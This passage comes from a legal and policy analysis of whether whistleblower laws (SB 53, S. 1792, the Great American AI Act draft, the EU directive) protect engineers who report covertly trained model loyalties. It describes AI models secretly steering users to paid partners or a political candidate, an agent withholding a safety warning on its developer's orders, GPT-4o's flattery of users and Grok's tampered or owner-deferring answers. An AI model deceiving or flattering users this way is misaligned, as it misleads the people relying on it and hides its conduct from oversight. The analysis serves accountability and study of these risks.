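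Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792 and as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. If the rest of the text is as similar as they suggest, the three orders would be treated as they are under the original bill. The commercial order would count as lawbreaking, and the control order as lawbreaking or a danger to national security. Whether the political order is covered would depend on the FTC's theory or a government contract.

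The amendment had a modest chance of becoming law. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 shows that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning it was neither adopted nor rejected and a senator could still call it up. Senators submitted more than 200 other amendments to the same bill that day, and most amendments of this kind never get a vote of their own. Even without such a vote, House and Senate negotiators can add a provision to the final text, which Congress usually completes in December.

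### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of national rules for AI. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, and to hire federally licensed auditors. The whistleblower provisions in Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) copy most of S. 1792, including who can receive reports, the procedure and the double back pay, but change what people may report.

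| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of federal law | Related to AI's development, deployment or use, or committed during it | Related to AI's development, deployment or operation |
| Danger to the public | Covered if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Only through a reference to the Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Lapses that could allow theft of the technology | Covered | No separate protection |
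| Refusing an illegal order | Not covered | Only through the same reference |
| Common products with AI embedded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| State laws on model development | Unaffected | Suspended for three years |

Section 113 omits the words "committed during", which could matter a great deal. In S. 1792 they make clear that the violation must be connected with AI but the law can be about anything. In section 113, "related to" could describe either the violation or the law. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* uses the second, narrower reading, describing the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law". The FTC Act isn't an AI law, so on that reading the section wouldn't protect someone who reported the commercial order as consumer deception.

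Another section of the draft could help the engineer by raising the penalties for wire fraud when the offender uses AI. The wire fraud statute would then contain a rule about AI, so a report that the company was defrauding shoppers through its model would better fit even the narrow reading. This wouldn't help if the model only praised the partner hotel.

Section 113 of the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. This could be the draft's broadest protection or have no effect. The two paragraphs protect employees who report lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a danger to the public's health or safety that is "substantial and specific", as well as those who refuse to obey an order that would require breaking the law. If all of that applied to private AI workers, section 113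 would cover more than S. 1792 and would not have that bill's clause about the employer's response, but it would leave out national security.

It would also be the only federal proposal with a category that obviously fits the political order. The board that hears federal employees' cases has defined abuse of authority as an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits the official or people the official favours. A chief executive who secretly makes the company's model favour a preferred candidate is doing something very similar. The definition refers to federal officials, so a court would have to adapt it to a private company.

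The company would argue that the two paragraphs protect only federal employees and job applicants, so an engineer at a private developer can't make a disclosure "under" them. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave words without effect, which supports the engineer's reading. The sponsor's summary supports the company's, since it doesn't mention dangers or abuse of authority. The sentence is too unclear for anyone to rely on safely. The drafters could remove the doubt by listing the protected subjects in section 113 itself.

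The draft's auditors might find a hidden loyalty without a whistleblower, because developers would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. But they would be checking compliance and the control of catastrophic risks, not whether the model favors particular hotels. An engineer who answered an auditor's questions candidly might also be unprotected. Section 113 protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and people "working for the employer" who can address the misconduct. It is unclear whether an auditor works for the employer, because the developer pays the auditor but the draft requires the auditor to be independent of the industry.

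### What the draft would do to SB 53

Section 121 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would not affect state laws about how companies deploy, offer or use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts it with an earlier proposal for a ten-year halt to state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

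The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the draft would "federalize", or replace with national rules. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce those rules. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, whereas SB 53 has no daily multiplier. If a developer breached its framework by leaving a training run out of its log for a month, the maximum fine could reach about $30 million instead of $1 million.

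It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive. They are in California's Labor Code, and Trahan's office says that general labour protections would remain, but these rules apply only to frontier developers. The engineer could argue that a ban on firing whistleblowers regulates employment, not model development. The company would reply that the draft's sponsors expressly meant to replace state whistleblower standards for frontier AI, and the sponsors' explanation supports that.

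A Californian engineer reporting one of the three orders would lose less than this suggests. SB 53's danger route hardly ever fits a hidden loyalty, and a broken framework promise would become a breach of federal law, which is covered by section 1102.5, a general law that would remain in force. State consumer protection statutes would also remain in force, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so the engineer could still report the commercial order to California's attorney general as deception.

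The more practical loss would be inside the company, since the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft doesn't require developers to tell employees their rights or give them an anonymous internal channel, both of which SB 53 requires. If courts read section 113 narrowly, the safety staff whom SB 53 protects would also lose their protection for warning of catastrophic but legal dangers, and would be worse off even though the draft offers better remedies.

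### The FRONTIER Act and the FTC Whistleblower Act

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported on July 23 that a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), takes its audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the Great American AI Act. Sections 111 and 112 of that draft cover these requirements, but an employee shouldn't assume that the bill also includes the protections in section 113. Even without them, the bill would create another federal statute whose violations the Californian engineer could report under section 1102.5.

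The FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026 would protect people who report to the FTC, whatever their industry. It fits the commercial order best, because the FTC already handles undisclosed paid recommendations. The agency might also handle cases where the political or control order deceives users. S. 1792 would also protect an AI engineer who reported the same deception to the FTC, but under the FTC bill nobody would have to argue about what counts as AI or whether a breach relates to it. The FTC bill would help little with dangers that deceive no consumer, such as weak protection of a model's weights.

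### Bills that lapse in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. S. 1792, H.R. 3460, the FRONTIER Act and the FTC Whistleblower Act will lapse if they haven't passed both houses by then, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. The Great American AI Act was still an unintroduced draft when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it in June, so its sponsors would have to introduce it in the new Congress anyway. The defence-bill amendment will survive only if its text gets into the final defence law.

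Democrats will control both houses from January. The clearest sign of their views on these proposals is that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft Great American AI Act within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House because some in the industry and members of Congress opposed it. The new majority may still want the draft's whistleblower section, since Trahan is a Democrat and the section has little to do with the fight over state laws.

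S. 1792 has fewer obvious opponents. Its six original sponsors were split evenly between the parties, and it doesn't affect state law. But it made no progress in its first year, and Grassley will be in the minority. The president would also have to sign it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, though a ban on retaliation requires much less of a company than an audit does.

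An engineer who receives one of the orders now, and is fired before a new law is enacted, can't count on that law for protection. Courts generally presume that a new statute doesn't apply to conduct before its enactment, and S. 1792 has no provision that overrides this presumption. A new law might still cover retaliation that happens after it takes effect, just as section 806 might cover retaliation that happens after a company lists its shares.

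## Commercial and political manipulation below the catastrophic-risk threshold

If S. 1792 became law, an engineer reporting the political order would still have to say which law it broke or whom it endangered. The other statutes have similar requirements. The table applies each statute's test to the three orders, assuming the engineer can prove that the chief executive gave them.

| Law | What a report must concern | Smallest harm that counts | Commercial order | Political order | Control order |
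|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, dangers | A danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No | No | Only in extreme cases |
| SB 53, violations | A breach of the act's transparency rules | None | Only if the company broke its framework or misreported the model | Same | Same |
| New York, section 740 | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | None stated | Yes, as deception | Doubtful | Yes, if someone could be hurt |
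| S. 1792 | A breach of federal law connected with AI, or a poor response to a danger to safety, health or national security | None stated | Yes, as deception | Doubtful | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | A breach of federal law related to AI | None | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Fraud, or a breach of the securities laws | No figure, but it must usually matter to investors | Possibly, as wire fraud | Depends on what the company told investors | Yes |
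| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of a listed EU law, including the AI Act | None for model documentation; "significant harm" for the ban on manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for harm, but removing that threshold would not protect someone who reports an order to slant a model politically, because such an order threatens neither safety nor anyone's money. EU law protects such a person better because false model documentation is a breach whether or not the slant harms anyone.

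The harm is also spread thinly across many people. The New Republic describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian whose 2026 ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded the ballot to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told it his values, and narrowed the race to two Democrats within half an hour. Suppose 10 million people did the same with a secretly slanted model, and it changed one vote in 500. That would move 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. No voter would have lost money or been injured, and most would probably say the assistant had been useful.

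### The free speech defence

The company could go further and argue that it has a constitutional right to give the political order. Its main authority would be *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. But *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024) explains that the Court also confirmed platforms' right to select and arrange what they publish. The company could argue that if choosing other people's posts is protected speech, composing its own answers must be too.

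Elon Musk's xAI makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against Colorado. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company calls developing an AI model an "expressive act" and says that the state's law on algorithmic discrimination would force it to change its message. The obvious comparison is a newspaper, whose owner may order the editors to support a candidate with no legal duty to tell readers about the order.

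Courts haven't decided whether the comparison holds. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The case later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so no appeals court ruled on the point. The free speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the judge had wrongly relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the choices to an AI. That doubt applies much less to the political order, because a person chose the slant.

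Rulings on recommendation algorithms have the same limit. *Moody* left open how far its protection reaches, and JOLT Digest uses that gap to argue that free speech shouldn't block Illinois's lawsuit over TikTok's feed, which the state says aims only to keep people watching. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), a federal judge refused to suspend California's restrictions on personalised feeds, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the result for protecting a platform that blocks a post but not one that recommends it. A company defending the political order would answer that its model had a message, whereas a feed driven by clicks has none.

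A free-speech defense is awkward for the company, because it has to claim as its own opinion something it hid from users. The engineer has the better argument here. Anyone may publish an openly partisan chatbot, but it is wrong to present an assistant as impartial after training it to take a side. The Constitution doesn't protect fraud or misleading advertising, so a state can punish a false claim about the product without regulating what the product says about a candidate.

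The argument is strong if the company advertised neutrality and weaker if it said nothing. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and several justices stressed that the government needs more than falsehood to punish a lie, such as harm or a gain to the liar. Paid subscriptions would count as such a gain. A free chatbot whose maker never mentioned politics is more like the newspaper.

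Whether or not a model's answers are protected speech, a ban on retaliation doesn't restrict them and only stops the company from punishing the employee. The free speech question matters to the employee only because a slant that the Constitution protects can't be illegal. Courts haven't settled that question, but reasonable cause to believe the slant is illegal is enough for whistleblower protection.

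### When a slant becomes an illegal campaign contribution

The engineer might have a clearer violation to report under federal election law, which forbids corporations to give federal candidates money or anything else of value. But since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), corporations may spend unlimited amounts on their own political messages if they act independently of the candidates. AI companies already spend openly on politics. WYSU (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, and that political committees affiliated with the wider Public First network had spent $16.6 million on congressional races.

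A chief executive who, acting alone, orders that a model favour a candidate probably breaks no election law. Because the order does not have the model tell anyone how to vote, it probably also falls outside the rules that make independent spenders report messages openly urging a candidate's election.

If a company instead spends money at a candidate's request, or in consultation with the campaign, the law treats the spending as a contribution to the candidate, which a corporation may not make. For example, if the campaign manager sent the chief executive a list of points to emphasise and the post-training team turned it into training examples, the staff's time would be a contribution in kind. A knowing and wilful violation worth $25,000 or more in a year is a felony. At the median pay for an Anthropic engineer that Gitau and colleagues cite, one engineer's time would exceed that amount in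 about two and a half weeks.

In its defence, the company would say that a chatbot's answers fall under a Federal Election Commission (FEC) exemption, which covers most material that people post online without paying another site to carry it. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the FEC had gone too far by applying the exemption to costs such as salaries and research, in a case about a group that had openly coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. On that reasoning, the engineer's hours could count as a contribution even if the answers didn't. The company might also claim the exemption for news and commentary, though nobody appears to have tested it on a chatbot.

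The company could also deny that it meant to influence an election. The FEC dismissed Republican complaints that Twitter had illegally helped Joe Biden by restricting a newspaper story about his son, and that Gmail's spam filter favoured Democrats. In each case it accepted that the company had commercial reasons. Outsiders had little evidence against that explanation, but an engineer who heard the chief executive name the candidate they wanted to help would have much more.

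The engineer may see no sign that the campaign was involved, since the conversation with the candidate probably took place somewhere else. An order would suggest a crime if it began "her people have asked for this" rather than "I want us to help her", which suggests a preference. California's section 1102.5 would protect an engineer who heard the first version and reported it to the FEC or the Justice Department, and S. 1792 would cover the report because it concerns a breach of federal law. The Great American AI Act draft might not, since election law isn't AI law.

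Protection doesn't depend on the FEC acting, which matters because the FEC needs four votes from its six commissioners to act and often splits along party lines. In a race for state office, state law applies instead. California lets companies give to state candidates up to a limit, so to be protected, the engineer would have to believe that the help exceeded the limit or that nobody had declared it.

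### Whether high thresholds are worth keeping

Most arguments for a high threshold are about companies' duties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must assess, publish and report, and they can't do that for every harm a chatbot might cause. A numerical threshold gives them something definite to plan around.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support new protections but warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff take technical secrets to competitors. They think S. 1792 strikes a sensible balance by protecting reports to officials or within the company about "substantial and specific" dangers, and they accept that reports of highly speculative harms will probably go unprotected.

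A narrow law may also be the only one that passes. After Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature, and Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act lost all its whistleblower protections before the governor signed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The federal FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections either. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident to the government, so an employee could make a report and then be fired for it.

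This record shows that whistleblower provisions are easy to trade away, but not that SB 53's figures won it any votes. In June 2025, when SB 53 still covered all employees, Bullock and Arnold noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both usually wary of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to bills like SB 53.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that, read literally, SB 53 would not protect someone who warned the government about a risk of 49 deaths. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they happened at different times and in different ways. The institute expects the threshold to discourage people from reporting, because nobody can work out in advance exactly how much harm a new kind of model will do. OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who had warned early that chatbots could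 contribute to psychotic episodes. That risk would probably not meet SB 53's test, though it is plainly a danger to public health under S. 1792.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company releasing a model that could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, even though staff know its safeguards are weak. That damage would also fall far short of $1 billion.

These drawbacks seem to outweigh what the threshold achieves in a whistleblower law. A duty to assess risks needs a boundary because complying takes work, but a ban on retaliation only requires the company not to punish someone for reporting. California could keep its figures for the frameworks and drop them for reports. Weak claims can be discouraged in other ways. Section 740, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, lets a court order an employee who sues without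 any basis in law or fact to pay the employer's legal fees. The risk of paying those fees will deter some honest people too, but it doesn't require them to estimate casualties before they report.

### Protecting reports of smaller dangers

The simplest fix would be to extend SB 53 to all employees and have it cover reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, not only catastrophic risk. Federal law already gives railroad workers comparable protection for reporting hazardous conditions. Illinois's general whistleblower statute also covers dangers to "employees, public health, or safety", according to a LawAI commentary. An Illinois engineer therefore isn't limited to the narrow terms of SB 315.

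This would cover the control order whenever the agent's work affects people's safety, as with the withheld warning about the chemical plant. It would cover the commercial order only occasionally, for instance if the model steered patients towards a partner's less suitable medicine.

The phrase "danger to the public health or safety" in New York's whistleblower law wouldn't cover harm to the political order. The state's courts have read it narrowly. In one ruling, available on the legal database Leagle, an employer's alleged failure to check whether job applicants could legally work posed no such danger, even though federal law required the checks. Another employee lost on the same test in the New York Appellate Division's decision in *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group, Inc.* (2003). Both cases applied older wording, which required a worker to show both a broken law and a danger. New York now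 accepts either, but the meaning of "danger" hasn't changed, and a lost election would be hard to fit into it.

A protected warning may also fail to prompt any action. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. The engineer who reported the control order this way could keep their job while the model stayed in use.

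### Adding political and economic harms

Legislators could instead lengthen the list of harms. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill whose list of AI incidents includes "scheming behavior" and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, alongside threats to critical infrastructure. A whistleblower law that borrowed this list might cover the commercial order, since a model that secretly sends shoppers to partners takes them away from rivals. It could also cover the control order if "scheming" included deceiving a user on the developer's behalf. The political order would still need a new entry, such as covert interference in elections, because giving a voter a slanted answer doesn't take away any of their civil liberties.

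Adding harms to SB 53's list would achieve nothing by itself, because a listed harm must also cause the deaths or the billion-dollar loss. If the new law required "serious" erosion instead, the engineer would again have to predict an effect that nobody can measure beforehand.

A more worrying problem is that the officials who receive reports might use them for political ends. Missouri's attorney general opened his inquiry into AI companies because he disliked a chatbot's answer. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that a few months earlier Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies over the opposite suspicion, that officials had pushed them to censor AI products. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* warns that officials are pressing developers to make answers fit the officials' own politics.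 A law that made "political bias" a reportable harm would give such officials a steady supply of complaints. Any new category of reportable harm should therefore require a secret instruction, so that an unwelcome answer alone would not qualify.

### A duty to disclose deliberate loyalties

That condition suggests a simpler rule that would make the secrecy itself illegal. The California Legislature listed seven items for SB 53's transparency reports, and it could add an eighth that names any person, company, party or cause the developer has deliberately trained the model to favour.

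All three orders would then break the law as soon as the company released the model without the notice. The engineer wouldn't have to show that anyone had lost money, been hurt or voted differently. Section 1102.5 would protect the report whatever the engineer's job, and the attorney general could pursue the violation. A federal version of the law would bring the orders under S. 1792 too.

The duty would need careful wording, because all post-training favours something, including politeness and caution about weapons. Limiting it to cases with an identifiable beneficiary would exclude most of that, and limiting it to deliberate training would exclude accidental tendencies. An engineer who spoke up during training would be reporting a breach that hadn't happened yet, so the law should also protect reports of planned concealment, as the EU directive does for breaches that are very likely to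 occur.

The main threat to this repair is again free speech, because the state would be compelling companies to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California, blocked a state law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to speak on contested political questions. A company would make the same argument against having to disclose that its model favours a candidate. California has had more success requiring companies to disclose facts about training. xAI sued to stop a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported in spring 2026 that a trial court had refused to suspend the law and that xAI's appeal was pending.

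Whom a company trained its model to favour is a fact, and only the company is certain to know it. A duty to disclose it is safest from legal challenge when the company's order was commercial, since advertisers have long had to disclose paid endorsements. The duty is most open to challenge when the order was political, which is also when it is most needed. If the notice were published, rather than filed confidentially with a regulator as model documentation is in the EU, users could at least decide for themselves what to make of a partisan assistant.

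## Reporting a suspicion that cannot be proved

A duty to disclose deliberate loyalties would mainly help an engineer who knew that a loyalty was deliberate. If the chief executive gave the order to somebody else, the engineer might notice only that the model has started to favour the partner's hotels. Somebody may have deliberately trained it to do so, or the text it learned from may contain more praise for that chain. The company may also reward answers that lead to a completed booking, which would favour the chain with the quickest booking page even if nobody intended to favour that chain.

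Whistleblower laws require people to have some basis for their belief, but not proof. Three incidents in 2025 show how hard it is to identify the cause of a model's behaviour from the behaviour alone.

### What users saw and what the companies said

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users found it too flattering, and that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. A suspicious user might have concluded that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to keep people hooked. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

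OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more ordinary explanation. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Although it had the weights, the data and the test results, it offered this only as an early assessment. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were right, but they had only an impression, the test scores were good, and the company released the model.

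Less than three weeks later, xAI's Grok spent several hours raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. This time, according to xAI, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt is the set of standing written instructions that a model reads before each conversation.

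xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Outsiders had to take the company's word for who had authorised what, but an employee who could see the prompt's edit history could have checked.

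In July, users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), a programmer, describes in *Grok* asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The reasoning it displayed included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for Grok's own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides despite the one-word limit.

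The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it instructed the model to look for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that the model, when asked for its own view, looked up Musk's because he owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15 and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to reason independently. According to The Decoder, xAI had also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, which suggests that the tendency came at least partly from training.

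Grok's July answers looked much more like loyalty to the boss than its May answers did, but if xAI's accounts are right, only the May episode involved an instruction. Both episodes also left traces that a well-made hidden loyalty wouldn't, because Grok showed its searches on screen and users could get it to recite its prompt.

### How sure the reporter must be

California's section 1102.5 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation. SB 53 uses the same words for retaliation claims, but it opens its anonymous internal channel to any covered employee who "believes in good faith" that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An honest belief meets the good-faith standard even if the evidence is thin.

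The Institute for Law & AI points out that a covered employee can use the anonymous internal channel as SB 53 intends and still lose their anonymity. If the company then punishes them, they have no claim under the act, because an honest hunch isn't reasonable cause. Legislators could fix this by protecting good-faith reports made through the channel. This would burden companies little, since the accusation stays inside the company.

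The reasonable-cause test is fairly generous in practice because a jury usually applies it. In the Ninth Circuit case *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022), Aaron Killgore was a manager at a consultancy preparing an environmental assessment for the Army Reserve. An Army official told his team to leave out years of helicopter training at the site, saying the instruction came from her superiors. She also told Killgore that his team should keep no written record of the issue. He objected that the omission broke environmental law, and his employer fired him.

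A trial judge ruled that Killgore couldn't reasonably have believed his instructions were illegal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and left the question to a jury. It also rejected the argument that no violation could occur until someone signed the assessment, so an engineer can report a slanted model before the company releases it. Killgore's separate claim for refusing to break the law failed because he complained about the instructions but never refused to follow them.

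Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that the conduct they report violates one of the laws it lists. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board required that the belief be sincere, and that it be reasonable for somebody "with the same training and experience" who knows the same facts. Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for a company that ran drug trials, and they reported that colleagues had recorded false times for tests. A judge dismissed their claims, partly because they hadn't described a fraud that had already taken place. The board revived the claims and held that the law protects an employee who reports a violation that hasn't happened yet if known facts suggest it is likely.

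Federal courts accept this test but disagree about how much evidence of fraud the employee needs. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama decided *Ronnie v. Office Depot, LLC*. Chris Ronnie, a senior financial analyst, was in much the same position as the evaluator. He found that Office Depot was using two mismatched sets of sales figures to calculate how much business it kept after closing stores. He told his managers, who asked him to find out why the figures differed and then dismissed him for failing to do so.

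The court ruled against Ronnie because he had not shown that anyone manipulated the figures on purpose or that the error was material, and "mere speculation or suspicion" wasn't enough. His managers had openly and repeatedly asked him to find the cause of the error, which didn't look like a cover-up. An AI company could also ask someone who reported a skewed model to find the cause, and that might be impossible. OpenAI investigated its own model with full access and reached only a tentative answer.

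According to the ruling, the appeal courts covering Pennsylvania and Ohio, among other states, follow the board's more lenient approach. Those covering New York and Virginia look for some indication of intent, materiality, reliance or loss. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings matter most to a Californian engineer, is somewhere in between. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), it required the employee's theory to resemble the basic elements of fraud, but it let two company lawyers go to trial even though they had only suggested investigating a possible fraud. The SEC's rules under Dodd-Frank also require a reasonable belief, but only in a "possible" violation.

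*Lachance v. White* (1999), a case about an Air Force employee who had criticised an education programme, set the test for federal employees. A "disinterested observer" who knows "the essential facts known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" must be able to reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed wrongdoing. The court held that an employee's own perspective isn't enough, even if colleagues share it, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 2012. An employee who could easily have opened a log that explained everything, and didn't, may lose, because the observer is assumed to know what was in it. The test would apply to the engineer only if the Great American AI Act draft became law and courts read it as importing the federal employees' rules.

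Article 6 of the EU whistleblower directive requires whistleblowers to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information is true and within the directive's scope. The directive defines information to include "reasonable suspicions". Its preamble extends protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence, but not to "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". Section 1102.5, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley don't mention suspicions, so the evaluator probably has the best chance of protection in Europe.

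The U.S. Senate bill S. 1792 would protect a person who reports an AI violation and, separately, a person who reports conduct that the person "reasonably believes" is one. Read literally, the bill would protect an employee who reported a mere hunch that turned out to be right, but the employee would still have to prove the violation, probably with documents that only the company holds.

### Wrong about the facts or wrong about the law

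An engineer makes a mistake of fact by reporting that the partner paid for its recommendations when the real cause was a quick booking page. If the engineer knows exactly what happened but wrongly thinks it illegal, that is a mistake of law. All these tests allow reasonable mistakes of fact. Protection for mistakes of law is more contentious, and it matters most for the political order, which may break no law.

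A California appeal court considered a mistaken report of lawbreaking in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce* (2025), which Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026) summarises. Manuel Contreras complained that colleagues doing similar work earned more than he did, and said this broke the state's Equal Pay Act. The act bans only pay gaps based on sex, race or ethnicity, and he didn't claim that any of these explained his. The company dismissed him. A jury found for him, but the trial judge set aside the whistleblower verdict because Contreras had misread the law.

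The appeal court restored the verdict. Contreras had spoken to an official at the state's labour agency, who said there might be a violation, and had read the agency's published FAQ, most of which didn't mention sex or race. A person without legal training could reasonably rely on these. An engineer who reported the political order could similarly rely on the FTC's proposal about secretly steered answers. But the employee must point to some legal foundation and can't rely on a law that doesn't exist, according to the law firm Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. An engineer who reported that the slant was "undemocratic" would probably not meet that condition.

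A post-training engineer's expertise makes a mistake of fact harder to excuse. Under the "training and experience" test, a court may expect the engineer to know that models pick up accidental biases and to have considered that explanation. It would expect much less knowledge of consumer or securities law, unless the whistleblower was one of the company's own lawyers. The EU directive also excuses a reasonable mistake about which laws it covers, which could help an engineer who wrongly assumed that it covered the Digital Services Act.

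### A ladder of evidence

No court has applied any of these tests to a hidden loyalty, so we can only predict when each law would start to protect the engineer, based on its wording and on cases in other industries. In the case of the commercial order, suppose the company has told users and investors that no partner can pay to influence an answer, and has promised in its SB 53 framework to log every change to its training data.

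**Biased outputs only.** The engineer asks the model 2,000 questions about hotels. The partner chain comes first in 38% of the answers, up from 21% before the last update. That gap is too large to be chance, but it could be unintended, and nothing connects it to a payment. Sarbanes-Oxley probably wouldn't protect a report of fraud on this evidence, since Ronnie had about as much evidence and lost. Section 1102.5 probably wouldn't either. Consumer law doesn't require intent, but the engineer would only be guessing that money had changed hands.

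Better tests could strengthen the case. If they showed that six partners all gained soon after signing contracts while comparable rivals didn't, a quick booking page would no longer explain the pattern, and a California jury might well find reasonable cause. The evaluator could run these tests too, but couldn't get stronger evidence than that.

**Unexplained training data.** The engineer finds 3,000 training examples that praise the partner, with no author and no log entry. A supplier might have included them by mistake, but deception is now much more likely than before, and section 1102.5 would probably protect a report. The missing log entry also breaks the framework's promise, whatever the reason. Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley remains doubtful because nothing yet points to intent.

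The company's response then becomes evidence of whether the suspicion is reasonable. The court in *Ronnie v. Office Depot, LLC* cited an earlier ruling that a company's explanations to the employee help determine this. A supplier's invoice for the 3,000 examples would weaken the engineer's case, while an instruction to put nothing in writing, like the one Killgore received, would strengthen it.

An access record shows that the chief executive's chief of staff uploaded the examples and skipped the normal review. The company might call this an unauthorized modification, as xAI did in May 2025, and the engineer couldn't disprove it. That would be a serious problem for someone prosecuting the chief executive, but it matters much less to the engineer's protection, because a senior aide secretly slanting the model is good evidence of a violation whether or not the chief executive knew. Killgore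 also had no document from the Army official's superiors.

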